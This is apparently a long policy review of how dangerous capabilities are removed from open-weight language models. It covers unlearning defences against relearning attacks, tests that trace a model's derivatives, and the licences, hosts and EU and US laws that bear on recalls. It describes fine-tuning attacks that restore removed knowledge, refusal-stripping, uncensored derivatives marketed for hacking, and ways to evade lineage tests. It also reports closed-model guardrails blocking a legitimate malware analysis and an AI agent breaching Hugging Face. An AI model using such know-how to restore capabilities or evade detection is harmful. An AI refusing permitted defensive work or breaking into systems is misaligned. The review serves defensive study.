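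Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, try to avoid this with Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU). They start from a model that has already been through unlearning, keep a frozen copy of it as a reference, and repeat three steps:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the forgotten answers, and record the change in its weights, Δ.
2. Add Δ to both the model and the reference.
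3. Train the model so that it withholds the forgotten answers even with Δ added, but otherwise behaves like the reference with Δ added.

The third step minimises

loss = forgetting loss(model + Δ) + λ × difference(reference + Δ, model + Δ)

where the difference is measured only on material the model should keep, and λ sets how much it counts. If the reference did not receive Δ, the loss would treat everything that fine-tuning teaches as damage, and the training would suppress ordinary learning along with relearning.

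The table shows the results of removing facts about invented authors from a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Recovery is how much the model's answers after an attack overlap with the forgotten ones. Randomly mismatched answers score about 20. The new task was sorting news articles by topic.

| Defence added to gradient difference | λ | Recovery after the attack | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
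| None | – | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Reference without Δ | 1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Reference with Δ (UMU) | 1 | 25.0 | 85.2% |
| Reference without Δ | 3 | 9.7 | 74.4% |
| Reference with Δ (UMU) | 3 | 11.3 | 84.6% |

At the higher λ, the two defences resisted the attack about equally well, but the one without Δ lowered the model's score on the new task by nearly 8 points, while UMU did not lower it. A short trial on news articles determines UMU's final version, which favours UMU here, but UMU also improved learning on three tasks not used in that trial.

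The forget set had only 40 questions, and the attacker trained on at most four of them, 10 percent of those available. When the attacker used 30 percent, at most twelve questions, recovery rose to 31.0 with UMU at the lower λ and 51.7 without UMU. The outcome also depended heavily on the original unlearning method. After RMU, the 10 percent attack raised the score to 88.0, and UMU reduced this only to 52.3.

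UMU did better on facts about real people, which the model had learned in pretraining, as it would have learned dangerous biology. Training on 10 percent of the forgotten facts restored 48.1 percent accuracy on the others after gradient difference, but only 11.1 percent with UMU. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless instructions restored 33.3 percent after gradient difference and 9.9 percent with UMU, which is useful evidence about ordinary derivatives. But each cleaned model needs its own rehearsal, and Li, Tao and colleagues leave open whether a recorded Δ can be reused on another model, so a developer might have to repeat the work for every existing derivative.

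### Changing the directions that relearning rarely restores

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied which parts of a model's activations unlearning changes. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mainly changed the few strong directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. Changes along the weak directions were much more likely to last. A simplified theory gives

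share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90 percent of the change along a strong direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack would reverse about 2 percent, and it would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 90.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the strong directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes the strong directions from the weight updates. To test these methods, they made the model unlearn a set of cybersecurity material, fine-tuned it on 80 percent of that material and asked it questions about the rest. The base method in the table, MLP Breaking, turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original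 direction.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity after unlearning | After relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU alone made little difference, but adding it to CIR cut the recovery from 17 points to under 6. The combination was less effective with RMU as the base method, where the score rose from 31.7 to 43.3 percent. The formula also implies that a long enough attack would reverse everything, but Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice because the attacker's updates along the weak directions tend to cancel out.

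Resistance to other attacks is a poor guide to resistance to relearning. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes a method that alternates between making a model uncertain about each word of the forgotten text and repairing its other abilities. It stops raising the uncertainty at 70 percent of the maximum. The method held up well against reworded questions, prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts, and several rounds of unlearning in a row.

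BLADE's unlearning did not survive fine-tuning. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, of 40 to 400 questions, lowered its combined score for forgetting and usefulness by an average of 69 percent, compared with 61 percent for a rival method. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that BLADE changes the model just enough to hide the facts, leaving no safety margin. That may be acceptable for a closed model if users can only send it prompts, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model.

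### Small changes to a test can overturn its result

At ICLR 2025, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a safeguard that looks durable in one test can fail after a small change to the test, such as a different random seed or fine-tuning setup. TAR was one of the methods they examined. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly for this reason, noting that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable.

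Later papers only partly meet this criticism. O'Brien and colleagues ran four attacks on each model, two that changed all the weights and two that trained adapters, but they describe only one learning rate and warn that stronger attacks probably exist. They published their models, so others can try stronger attacks. Li, Tao and colleagues used a stricter procedure, trying several learning rates and training lengths and reporting the most successful attack, but they gave the attacker very little data.

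*DETER* follows Rathi and Radford in tuning the attack's learning rate and measuring how much fine-tuning a model needs to match an unfiltered one. This is more informative than a pass or fail after a fixed number of steps, because a developer can compare the result with how much fine-tuning an attacker could do.

A test can also make a removal look weaker than it is. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding false biology documents to the last stage of training. The documents should not have taught the model any true facts, but they often raised its WMDP score. The researchers suspect that training on text that resembles biology helps a model exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the recovery in other fine-tuning experiments could have the same cause, so there is good reason to test on questions without answer options.

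### Blocking an attacker without blocking everyone else

UMU's new tasks, such as sorting news and solving school maths problems, are unrelated to the forgotten facts. Safety and usefulness conflict much more when someone fine-tunes a model on a subject close to the one removed. The papers used in O'Brien and colleagues' attack are ordinary research, and a company building an assistant for vaccine researchers might want to train on many of them. A defence that stops an attacker's model from learning from these papers would stop the company's model too.

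Filtering causes a milder form of this problem. A filtered model can still learn biology, but it starts with less, so the company has to teach it more. If the company succeeds and publishes the result, that derivative will have some of the dangerous knowledge even though nobody meant to restore it.

Hacking is even harder to separate from legitimate work. The biology filter could remove fewer than a tenth of the documents and leave most other abilities intact, but a filter strict enough to remove hacking skills would also remove much of what makes a model useful to programmers. This may be why Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro had a limited effect. Xiao and colleagues' better results on cybersecurity are consistent with this, because WMDP tests facts about hacking rather than the ability to break into a system.

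Removing a capability also requires deciding which knowledge is harmless and which is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP as their definition of dangerous biology and did not try to settle the question. A real developer would have to, and attackers could exploit whatever the definition left out.

### A clean model protects only its own descendants

If a developer filters the training data before a model's first release, every fine-tune and quantized copy starts without the capability. If it releases an unfiltered model first and trains a filtered one later, the first model and all its derivatives keep the capability, and no weight patch can pass the filtering on to them.

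B will remain the better choice for someone who wants the missing capability, at least until another developer releases a stronger model that has it. Until then, people can keep making new derivatives of B.

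## Can undeclared derivatives be identified from the models themselves?

A developer has to know which models descend from B before it can warn their makers or patch them, but publishers often don't record this. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, analysed more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face and estimated that only about a fifth had a model card naming the direct parent. But a derivative also carries traces of its parent in its weights and answers, which are harder to leave out than the parent's name on a model card.

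### Comparing weights

Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. Each layer has thousands of hidden units, and their order has no meaning. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, would not change the model's answers. When two developers train models separately, even on the same text, there is no reason for unit 5 to end up with the same role in both. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 5 in a derivative usually still resembles unit 5 in its parent more than it resembles any of the parent's other units.

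Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Take the same table of weights from both models, with one row per hidden unit, and measure how similar each row of the first is to each row of the second.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the paired rows have the same position. If there are h units and the pairing sends unit i to position π(i), calculate

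r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

4. Work out how often chance alone would produce an r at least this high (the p-value), and combine the p-values from all the layers.

With five units, a derivative would ideally give the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so r would be 1. Two unrelated models might give 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, so r would be −0.3. A random pairing of five units would be perfect about once in 120 tries, but a random pairing of thousands would practically never be.

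Zhu and colleagues proved that the p-values are exact if training treats all the units alike, as the usual methods do, so the tester can choose the false positive rate. With a threshold of 0.001, the test would flag one in a thousand pairs of independent models, whatever data they trained on. To check this, they trained two OLMo models on the same data, with different random starting weights and document orders. The test on weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so it found no relationship.

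They then tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design as Llama-7B. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on, so even heavy retraining doesn't always hide a model's origin. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

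### Comparing answers

A company that offers a derivative as an online service doesn't have to reveal the model's weights, so an outsider can only send it prompts. Simply measuring how much two models' outputs differ isn't a reliable way to tell whether one is derived from the other. CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than some independent models' outputs did.

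*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a suspect model derives from a supposed parent by comparing the suspect's similarity to that parent with its similarity to unrelated control models. The tester sends all the models random short texts that have no obvious continuation and records the next token each one gives. It reports a relationship only if the suspect's tokens match the supposed parent's significantly more often than they match those of every control.

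Suppose a suspect model agrees with B on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. By the test's formula, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 700,000 tries. If the suspect agreed with B on only 320, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six, and the tester would report nothing.

Nikolić and colleagues tried to identify derivatives by prompting over 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion weights each. With 3,000 prompts, their test found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real. When the test looked only for derivatives of one particular parent, nearly all the relationships it reported were real. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models.

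The results depend heavily on which models are used as controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision (the share of reported relationships that were real) fell to 55 percent on one set of models and below 10 percent on a more varied set. Two medical models may agree with each other far more than with general chatbots, even if neither descends from the other. Anyone looking for derivatives with dangerous biology knowledge would therefore need other biology models as controls.

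*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether models are related by using multiple-choice questions that the parent answers wrongly. It keeps only questions where the parent confidently picks the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, and where unrelated models seldom pick that option. On 40 such questions, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the base version 39 times, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8 percent of the related pairs with a false positive rate of 1 percent.

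A developer who kept a record of its training data can also test a suspect model using the order of the training documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests of this kind, which can work from the suspect model's outputs alone. They take a lot of resources to run, and an outsider can use them only if the developer discloses at least part of the order.

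### Parent, child or sibling?

The tests above can show that two models are related, but not how. Zhu and colleagues' test gives the same result for a parent and child as for two children of one parent. This matters if a dangerous capability first appeared in a fine-tune, because the fine-tune's descendants may have inherited it but its siblings would not have.

Horwitz and colleagues try to recover the whole family tree. They link models whose weights are close together, then determine the direction from the number of extreme values in the weights, measured by

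kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

where w is a weight and μ is the mean. In their experiments, kurtosis rose during general training and fell during specialised fine-tuning, so in a family of ordinary fine-tunes the model with the highest value is probably the ancestor. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both the distances and the directions.

The method's user has to know which kind of training each model had. The researchers had to reverse the rule for five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each more general than the last, and the method then got all but one link right. This requirement is a problem for language models with continued pretraining, which are popular and could fall under either the original rule or the reversed one.

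*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, by Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), tests one proposed parent and child at a time. The method builds a third model whose weights are

starting weights of the parent + parent's weights − child's weights

and asks all three models the same questions. A small network, trained on known families, judges whether the answers of the child and the third model together account for the parent's. The score is highest for a direct parent and falls with each generation. However, the method needs the weights the parent started from, which for a model trained from scratch are usually known only to its developer.

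TRACE, the method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* by Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), doesn't need weights. It needs the probability that each model assigns to a given text, which some online services provide. Fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and its children tend to inherit the increase. For each ordered pair of models, TRACE measures how much the log-probability of examples from each task rises from the first model to the second, then computes

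score = largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, size of the largest fall)

Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths and then fine-tunes the result on summarisation. Between the maths model and the final model, only summarisation improves, by 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Between the base model and the final model, maths improves by 0.8 and summarisation by 0.5, so the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the reverse direction, from the final model to the maths model, summarisation gets worse and the score is −0.5. The maths model, which is the final model's true parent, therefore gets the highest score.

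When Ogawa and colleagues had the actual training examples, TRACE identified the right parent for 74 percent of models. With other examples of the same tasks, which is all that an outsider would usually have, it identified 56 percent. Even the lower figure depends on the tester knowing the base model, every fine-tuning task and every model in the tree. Comparing weights found every link in the same trees, but not which model was the parent, so there is little reason to use TRACE on a model whose weights are public.

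| Method | What the tester needs | Models tested | Correct results | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights of both models | 21 language models | All 69 related pairs | Tester sets the false positive rate |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights of all the models, and the kind of training | Over 500, mainly image models | Right parent for 79 to 100% in most tests | Wrong parent for the rest |
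| Shang and colleagues | Weights of both models, and the parent's starting weights | Six families of language models, plus image models | 97 to 99% of related language models | 1 to 3% of unrelated ones flagged |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers, and suitable controls | Over 600 language models | 80 to 90% of derivatives | 5 to 10% of reported links wrong |
| Zhang, Safronov and Martin | Suspect's answers, and the parent's next-word scores | 56 language models | 87.8% of related pairs | 1% of unrelated pairs flagged |
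| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities of chosen texts | 25 trees of 7 or 9 language models | Right parent for 56 or 74% | Wrong parent for the rest |

### Did the derivative come from the original or the cleaned model?

A developer who has removed a capability also needs to know whether a derivative started from B or from B′. If B′ is an edited version of B, both models have the same hidden units in the same order, so B′, D1, D2 and the merge M would all look like relatives of B.

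Anyone with the files for B and B′ could try a simple calculation. With r = B′ − B as before, the share of the removal's change present in a derivative D is roughly

share = (D − B) · r / ‖r‖²

This value is close to 0 for D1, 1 for D2 and ½ for M if the fine-tuners' changes overlap little with r. If a fine-tune changed the weights far more than the removal did, even a slight overlap could distort the result, so the calculation would need testing on derivatives of known origin. The question is easier to answer if the developer trained B′ from new random weights on filtered data, because B and B′ are then independent and Zhu and colleagues' test can tell their descendants apart.

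### Merges, disguises and distilled students

Most of these methods assume that a model has one parent, and TRACE excludes merges. In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of unrelated image models and fine-tuned the results. They identified both parents every time, but the merges did not resemble both parents equally. One merge had a similarity of 0.98 to one parent and only 0.19 to the other, compared with about zero for an unrelated model. A parent with a small share in a merge of ten models might be hard to detect.

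Some models share only some of their parts with another model. For example, some of StripedHyena-Nous-7B's layers came from Mistral-7B, and Zhu and colleagues found the shared parts by testing each table of weights separately.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic weight test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which takes almost no compute and leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In most current language models, each hidden unit has a row in two different tables of weights, and anyone who shuffles one table must shuffle the other the same way to keep the model working. The second test matches the hidden units of one model to those of the other, once using each table, and checks whether the two sets of matches agree. They agree for related models, even after shuffling.

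This version lacks a proof, but it distinguished all the related pairs from the unrelated ones among the 21 Llama-type models. It still worked when the researchers replaced one of a derivative's 32 feed-forward blocks, the parts that contain these units, with a block twice as wide and trained from scratch. They tried this on each block in turn, not on all of them at once. The test also matched the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to those of the larger model from which Meta had pruned it.

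Tests based on a model's answers are easier to evade. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested their method against someone trying to avoid detection. A service's operator could add noise to the model's answers or filter out prompts that look like a test. Shang and colleagues did simulate attempts to avoid detection, and their method became less reliable when a language model was trained to give another model's answers to the test questions. They suggest that a fresh set of questions would solve this.

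Distilled students are the largest gap in these methods. Zhu and colleagues' test counts a student as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if it learned everything from B. Shang and colleagues tried to trace students by distilling them back into a model with the same design as the original and testing the result. With image classifiers, this identified 76 percent of students that had 65 percent accuracy and 36 percent of those with 49 percent accuracy. They didn't report a similar test on language models. Tests that compare models' answers might identify a student that imitated B on a wide range of texts, but a student trained only on B's maths solutions may share few of B's unusual answers.

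### Searching millions of files

Horwitz and colleagues took 35 seconds on a GPU to measure the distances between 10,000 simulated models, using one layer of each. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing Hugging Face's 3.2 million models would take about 41 days at the same speed. Language models would take longer because their layers are larger, and loading millions of files would add more time.

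A developer looking only for descendants of B needs about 3 million comparisons instead of 5 trillion, because it can compare each file with B alone. It can also skip models with an obviously different design, but it may then miss descendants that somebody pruned or rebuilt. In a Llama-type model with 7 billion weights, one table of the kind the weight test uses takes up about 90 megabytes of the 14-gigabyte file. Hugging Face is in the best position to run such a search because it already stores the files.

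False alarms matter much more at this scale. Suppose a million language models include 10,000 descendants of B. A test that finds 87.8 percent of them with a false positive rate of 1 percent would flag 8,780 real descendants and 9,900 unrelated models, so more than half of the notices would go to the wrong people. The basic weight test avoids this problem because its p-values for related models are very small. With a threshold of one in a trillion, a million comparisons would almost certainly produce no false alarms, and the test would still have identified all 69 related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

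It would therefore make sense to search public model files by comparing their weights, and to test a model's answers only when someone already suspects the service that runs it. Neither method would work on private models.

### Signed records and bills of materials

Willing publishers could make most of this investigation unnecessary by signing provenance records. These records identify files by their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher writes a statement such as "I made the file with this hash by fine-tuning the file with that hash" and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who made the statement and whether the file has changed since.

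An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base models, datasets and software. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing the parts of a program, can also describe AI models. If every derivative had such a list, a host could run a simple search to find everything made from B, including merges with several parents and students whose makers listed B as the teacher.

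Both are more precise than the base model field on a model's page. B and B′ have different hashes even if the developer published them under the same name, so the record shows which one the publisher used. Programs that quantize or merge models already read the parent files, so they could write the parents' hashes into the new file automatically. The record could also include a proof that someone applied a removal, like the cryptographic proof designed for personalised models.

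A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. A publisher could sign a claim that a model came from B′ when it really came from B, or leave out one parent of a merge. Hashes alone can't expose this, because changing a single weight gives a file a completely different hash. A weight test can check some of these claims, so it is useful even for models with signed records. The maker of an uncensored derivative can also publish it without a record, and models published before such records became common won't have one unless somebody writes it later.

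### Descent is not proof of the capability

The weight test works because a derivative keeps the arrangement of its parent's hidden units. That arrangement is unrelated to what either model knows about viruses, so the test can identify a model's parent but not whether the model has the dangerous knowledge. A descendant of B may have lost its biology knowledge through heavy pruning or long training on other subjects. A descendant of B′ may have regained that knowledge through fine-tuning, even though its weights still show that it came from the cleaned model. An independent model may have learned the same biology from the same public papers.

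Lineage is still useful for deciding what to test first, since a model's ancestry helps predict its abilities. A host could give every descendant of B a short multiple-choice test on dangerous biology and look more closely at those with high scores. A low score would not clear a model, so widely used derivatives would also need a relearning test.

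## Who can make the holders of derivatives act?

After someone finds a derivative of B, somebody still has to either persuade its holder to replace it or stop other people from getting it. Developers, sites that host model files, companies that run models for customers, and governments all have some power to do this, but each can affect only some of the copies.

### What a licence lets a developer demand

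Everyone who downloads B does so under its licence, but few developers have written their licences with a recall in mind. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba has used for many Qwen models, grants rights that are perpetual and irrevocable. Meta's licence for Llama 3 is stricter, because Meta can end it if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. But a company that has followed the terms can keep its copy even if Meta later finds that the model is dangerous.

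The 2022 licence for the original Stable Diffusion comes closer to allowing a recall, because it requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. With such a clause, B's developer could publish B′ as the latest version and ask everybody to switch. But the clause might not bind D1's users, because the maker of a derivative has to pass on the list of forbidden uses but can otherwise set different terms.

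To enforce a licence, a developer would have to find the holder, prove a breach and go to court, possibly abroad. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public. Licences also mostly restrict what people do with a model, so someone who only keeps a copy of a dangerous one may not have broken any rule.

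A developer can instead give people a reason to switch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that ending downloads slows a model's spread, though it can't undo the release, and that a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. This requires no legal power, since most users will move to B′ if it does their work better.

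### What a host can remove

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to remove content at its sole discretion if it has a concern, without having to prove a breach. But the same terms give every user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy and adapt public uploads through the site. When an account closes, Hugging Face doesn't delete copies that other users have made.

The site's content policy is more specific. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". This covers a model built for hacking. It fits D1 poorly if D1 is a customer-service model that happens to retain B's knowledge of viruses, because nobody designed D1 to do harm. Hugging Face could still remove D1 at its discretion,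 and ConductAtlas lists other options that range from asking the publisher for changes to disabling access and suspending the account.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker reported that it was an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and that similar models were still on the site in November. The same publisher offered another uncensored GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted certain conditions. A different publisher said its GLM-5.3 derivative was built for offensive hacking and that tests had shown it could write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. If the removed model's name drew attention to it, a publisher could avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

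It is also unclear what should be allowed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this was different from distributing such models to everyone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, argues that it only makes a model answer questions. Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, feels "a bit torn".

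Developers can also ask Hugging Face to remove a derivative on copyright grounds if it breaks their licence. Under the procedure described in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the publisher can contest the request, and the developer then has 14 business days to take legal action. However, it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since a training program rather than a person sets their values. Developers also can't use this route against a dangerous derivative that complies with the licence.

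Files that one site removes often remain available on another. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) follows up on the discovery of five Hugging Face pages whose model files contained malware or hidden instructions to AI agents. By November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five, but Ollama, another site that distributes models, still offered an identical copy of one file, with 173 downloads. In 2025, after the image-model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people, users uploaded some of them again to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes.

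Hosts could catch exact copies by sharing a list of the removed files' hashes, and altered copies by comparing weights. Casper and colleagues note that platforms of this size can struggle to find models that violate their policies. User reports help, but reporting a model on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to *Moderation*, the site's guide to reporting. If the model has dangerous biology knowledge, the discussion would also tell people where to find it.

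*The planets aligned* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia had confirmed a $12.9 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, the main host. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, helped lead a campaign to defend open models. Nvidia may therefore be reluctant to remove derivatives in large numbers.

### Companies that run the models

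Many people use an open model without having the file. As the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains, companies called inference providers can run open models in the cloud. A provider has as much control over its copy as the developer of a closed model has over its model, so it can switch all its customers from B to B′ at once.

Inference providers matter most for very large models. Few people have the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most of its users probably depend on somebody else's servers. Providers have no control over a small derivative that runs on a laptop.

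Businesses that run their own copies have to make the change themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Switching from B to B′ should be faster, because the two models behave alike on most tasks, but a company would still have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing.

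Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A developer that wanted to warn such businesses might not know they use its models.

### What EU law can reach

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

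The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products such as apps. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall aims to get the system back from the organisations using it, or to disable it. If the same meanings apply to models, B's developer can withdraw B by taking down the download page. The developer can't recall other people's copies or withdraw D1, so the Commission would need to deal with whoever counts as D1's provider.

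The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The main criterion is

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If the person modifying the model can't find out how much computing the original took, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

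Few derivatives come near this limit. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used about 0.06 percent as much text as the original training, and would have needed roughly 600 times as much to exceed a third. Abliteration, quantization and simple merging use almost no training. Under this criterion, hobbyists avoid duties meant for large companies, but somebody can also restore a dangerous capability and publish the result without becoming a provider. Article 93 then gives the Commission no power over that person.

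A voluntary code of practice accompanies the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because these models are hard to monitor after release.

A newer part of the Act applies to some derivatives directly. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It applies regardless of how much computing went into the app, and it includes free and open-source apps because the Act's exemption for them doesn't extend to prohibited practices.

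A ban like this works because the app has an obvious purpose. A similar ban for dangerous knowledge would be much harder to write, since D1 could be an ordinary assistant that learned a little virology along with everything else.

### What the United States has considered

American policy on open models relies less on legal orders. MacCarthy writes that the federal government's new safety review for AI models is voluntary, at least in name, and apparently excludes open-weight models.

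In November 2026, the chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They warn that foreign technology of this kind takes years and billions of dollars to remove once it is widespread. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the warning extends to the models.

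The chairs expect derivatives to be especially difficult, because products can contain them with no disclosure of their origin. They write that tracing them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, and that replacing them can take months. The two time estimates are compatible, because DoorDash might replace one model in six months, but finding and replacing every derivative in the economy would take much longer.

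Two of the report's 12 recommendations would make a recall possible. One is an AI bill of materials, and the other is a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. To comply, contractors would have to find out which base models their products use, and an agency could then tell them to replace B.

But the chairs are mainly concerned with dependence on China. A rule based on a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for one based on its capabilities, because it would bar a harmless Qwen derivative and allow an American model that could help someone make a weapon.

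MacCarthy proposes requiring tests for all highly capable models, open or closed, and banning those that fail. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that people still get weights from sites such as Hugging Face, or run models on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and that US law can reach all these companies. Controlling copies abroad would require international cooperation, particularly with China.

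A ban would probably end most commercial use of D1 in the United States. It would do much less to stop someone who had saved a copy or could download one from abroad, and a person determined to misuse the capability would have good reason to do either.

### The dispute over releases that nobody can undo

Because nobody can reliably recall a copy, much of the policy debate concerns what developers should do before they publish a model. Critics of mandatory testing argue that it is pointless for open models, since anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards. This is a good objection to testing only the model as released. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits in which testers have full access to the model and also fine-tune it as an attacker would. It considers such audits and filtering training data to be among the most important measures, and adds that withholding the weights of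 a high-risk model can be a strong defence.

Staged release is a less drastic option. A developer first gives a small group access, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts the safeguards before publishing the weights. Any capability removed during this period is absent from the version the public uses to make derivatives, as with Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which users run part of the network on their own machines and the developer keeps the remaining layers on a server. This is slow for language models because the two parts must exchange data for every token. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers don't yet know how hard that would be for a large model.

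Özcan and colleagues propose that access should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open, but a model that exceeded a danger threshold and was still valuable to science would go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly in any form, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Vetted access also carries the risk that one recipient leaks the weights, which can make the model public for good. Sandboxes mostly avoid this risk.

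Few developers describe using these measures. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Developers mentioned selecting training data for safety for six of the families, and reported testing the effects of tampering only for gpt-oss. They did not mention staged release for any of the ten, although some may have done more than they reported.

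Supporters of open release emphasise the downsides of these restrictions. Casper and colleagues, who want stronger safeguards, note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute credits open models with making AI more transparent and reducing market concentration.

Open models can also help with defence. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an AI agent in July 2026, the safety guardrails of leading closed models blocked its analysis of the malware. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter about the incident, argues that it counts against the claim that open models are the dangerous ones, since the attack came from a closed model. The incident is strong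 evidence that defenders need a model that will work with malware, but weaker evidence for giving everyone the weights, because the developer of a closed model could offer vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals.

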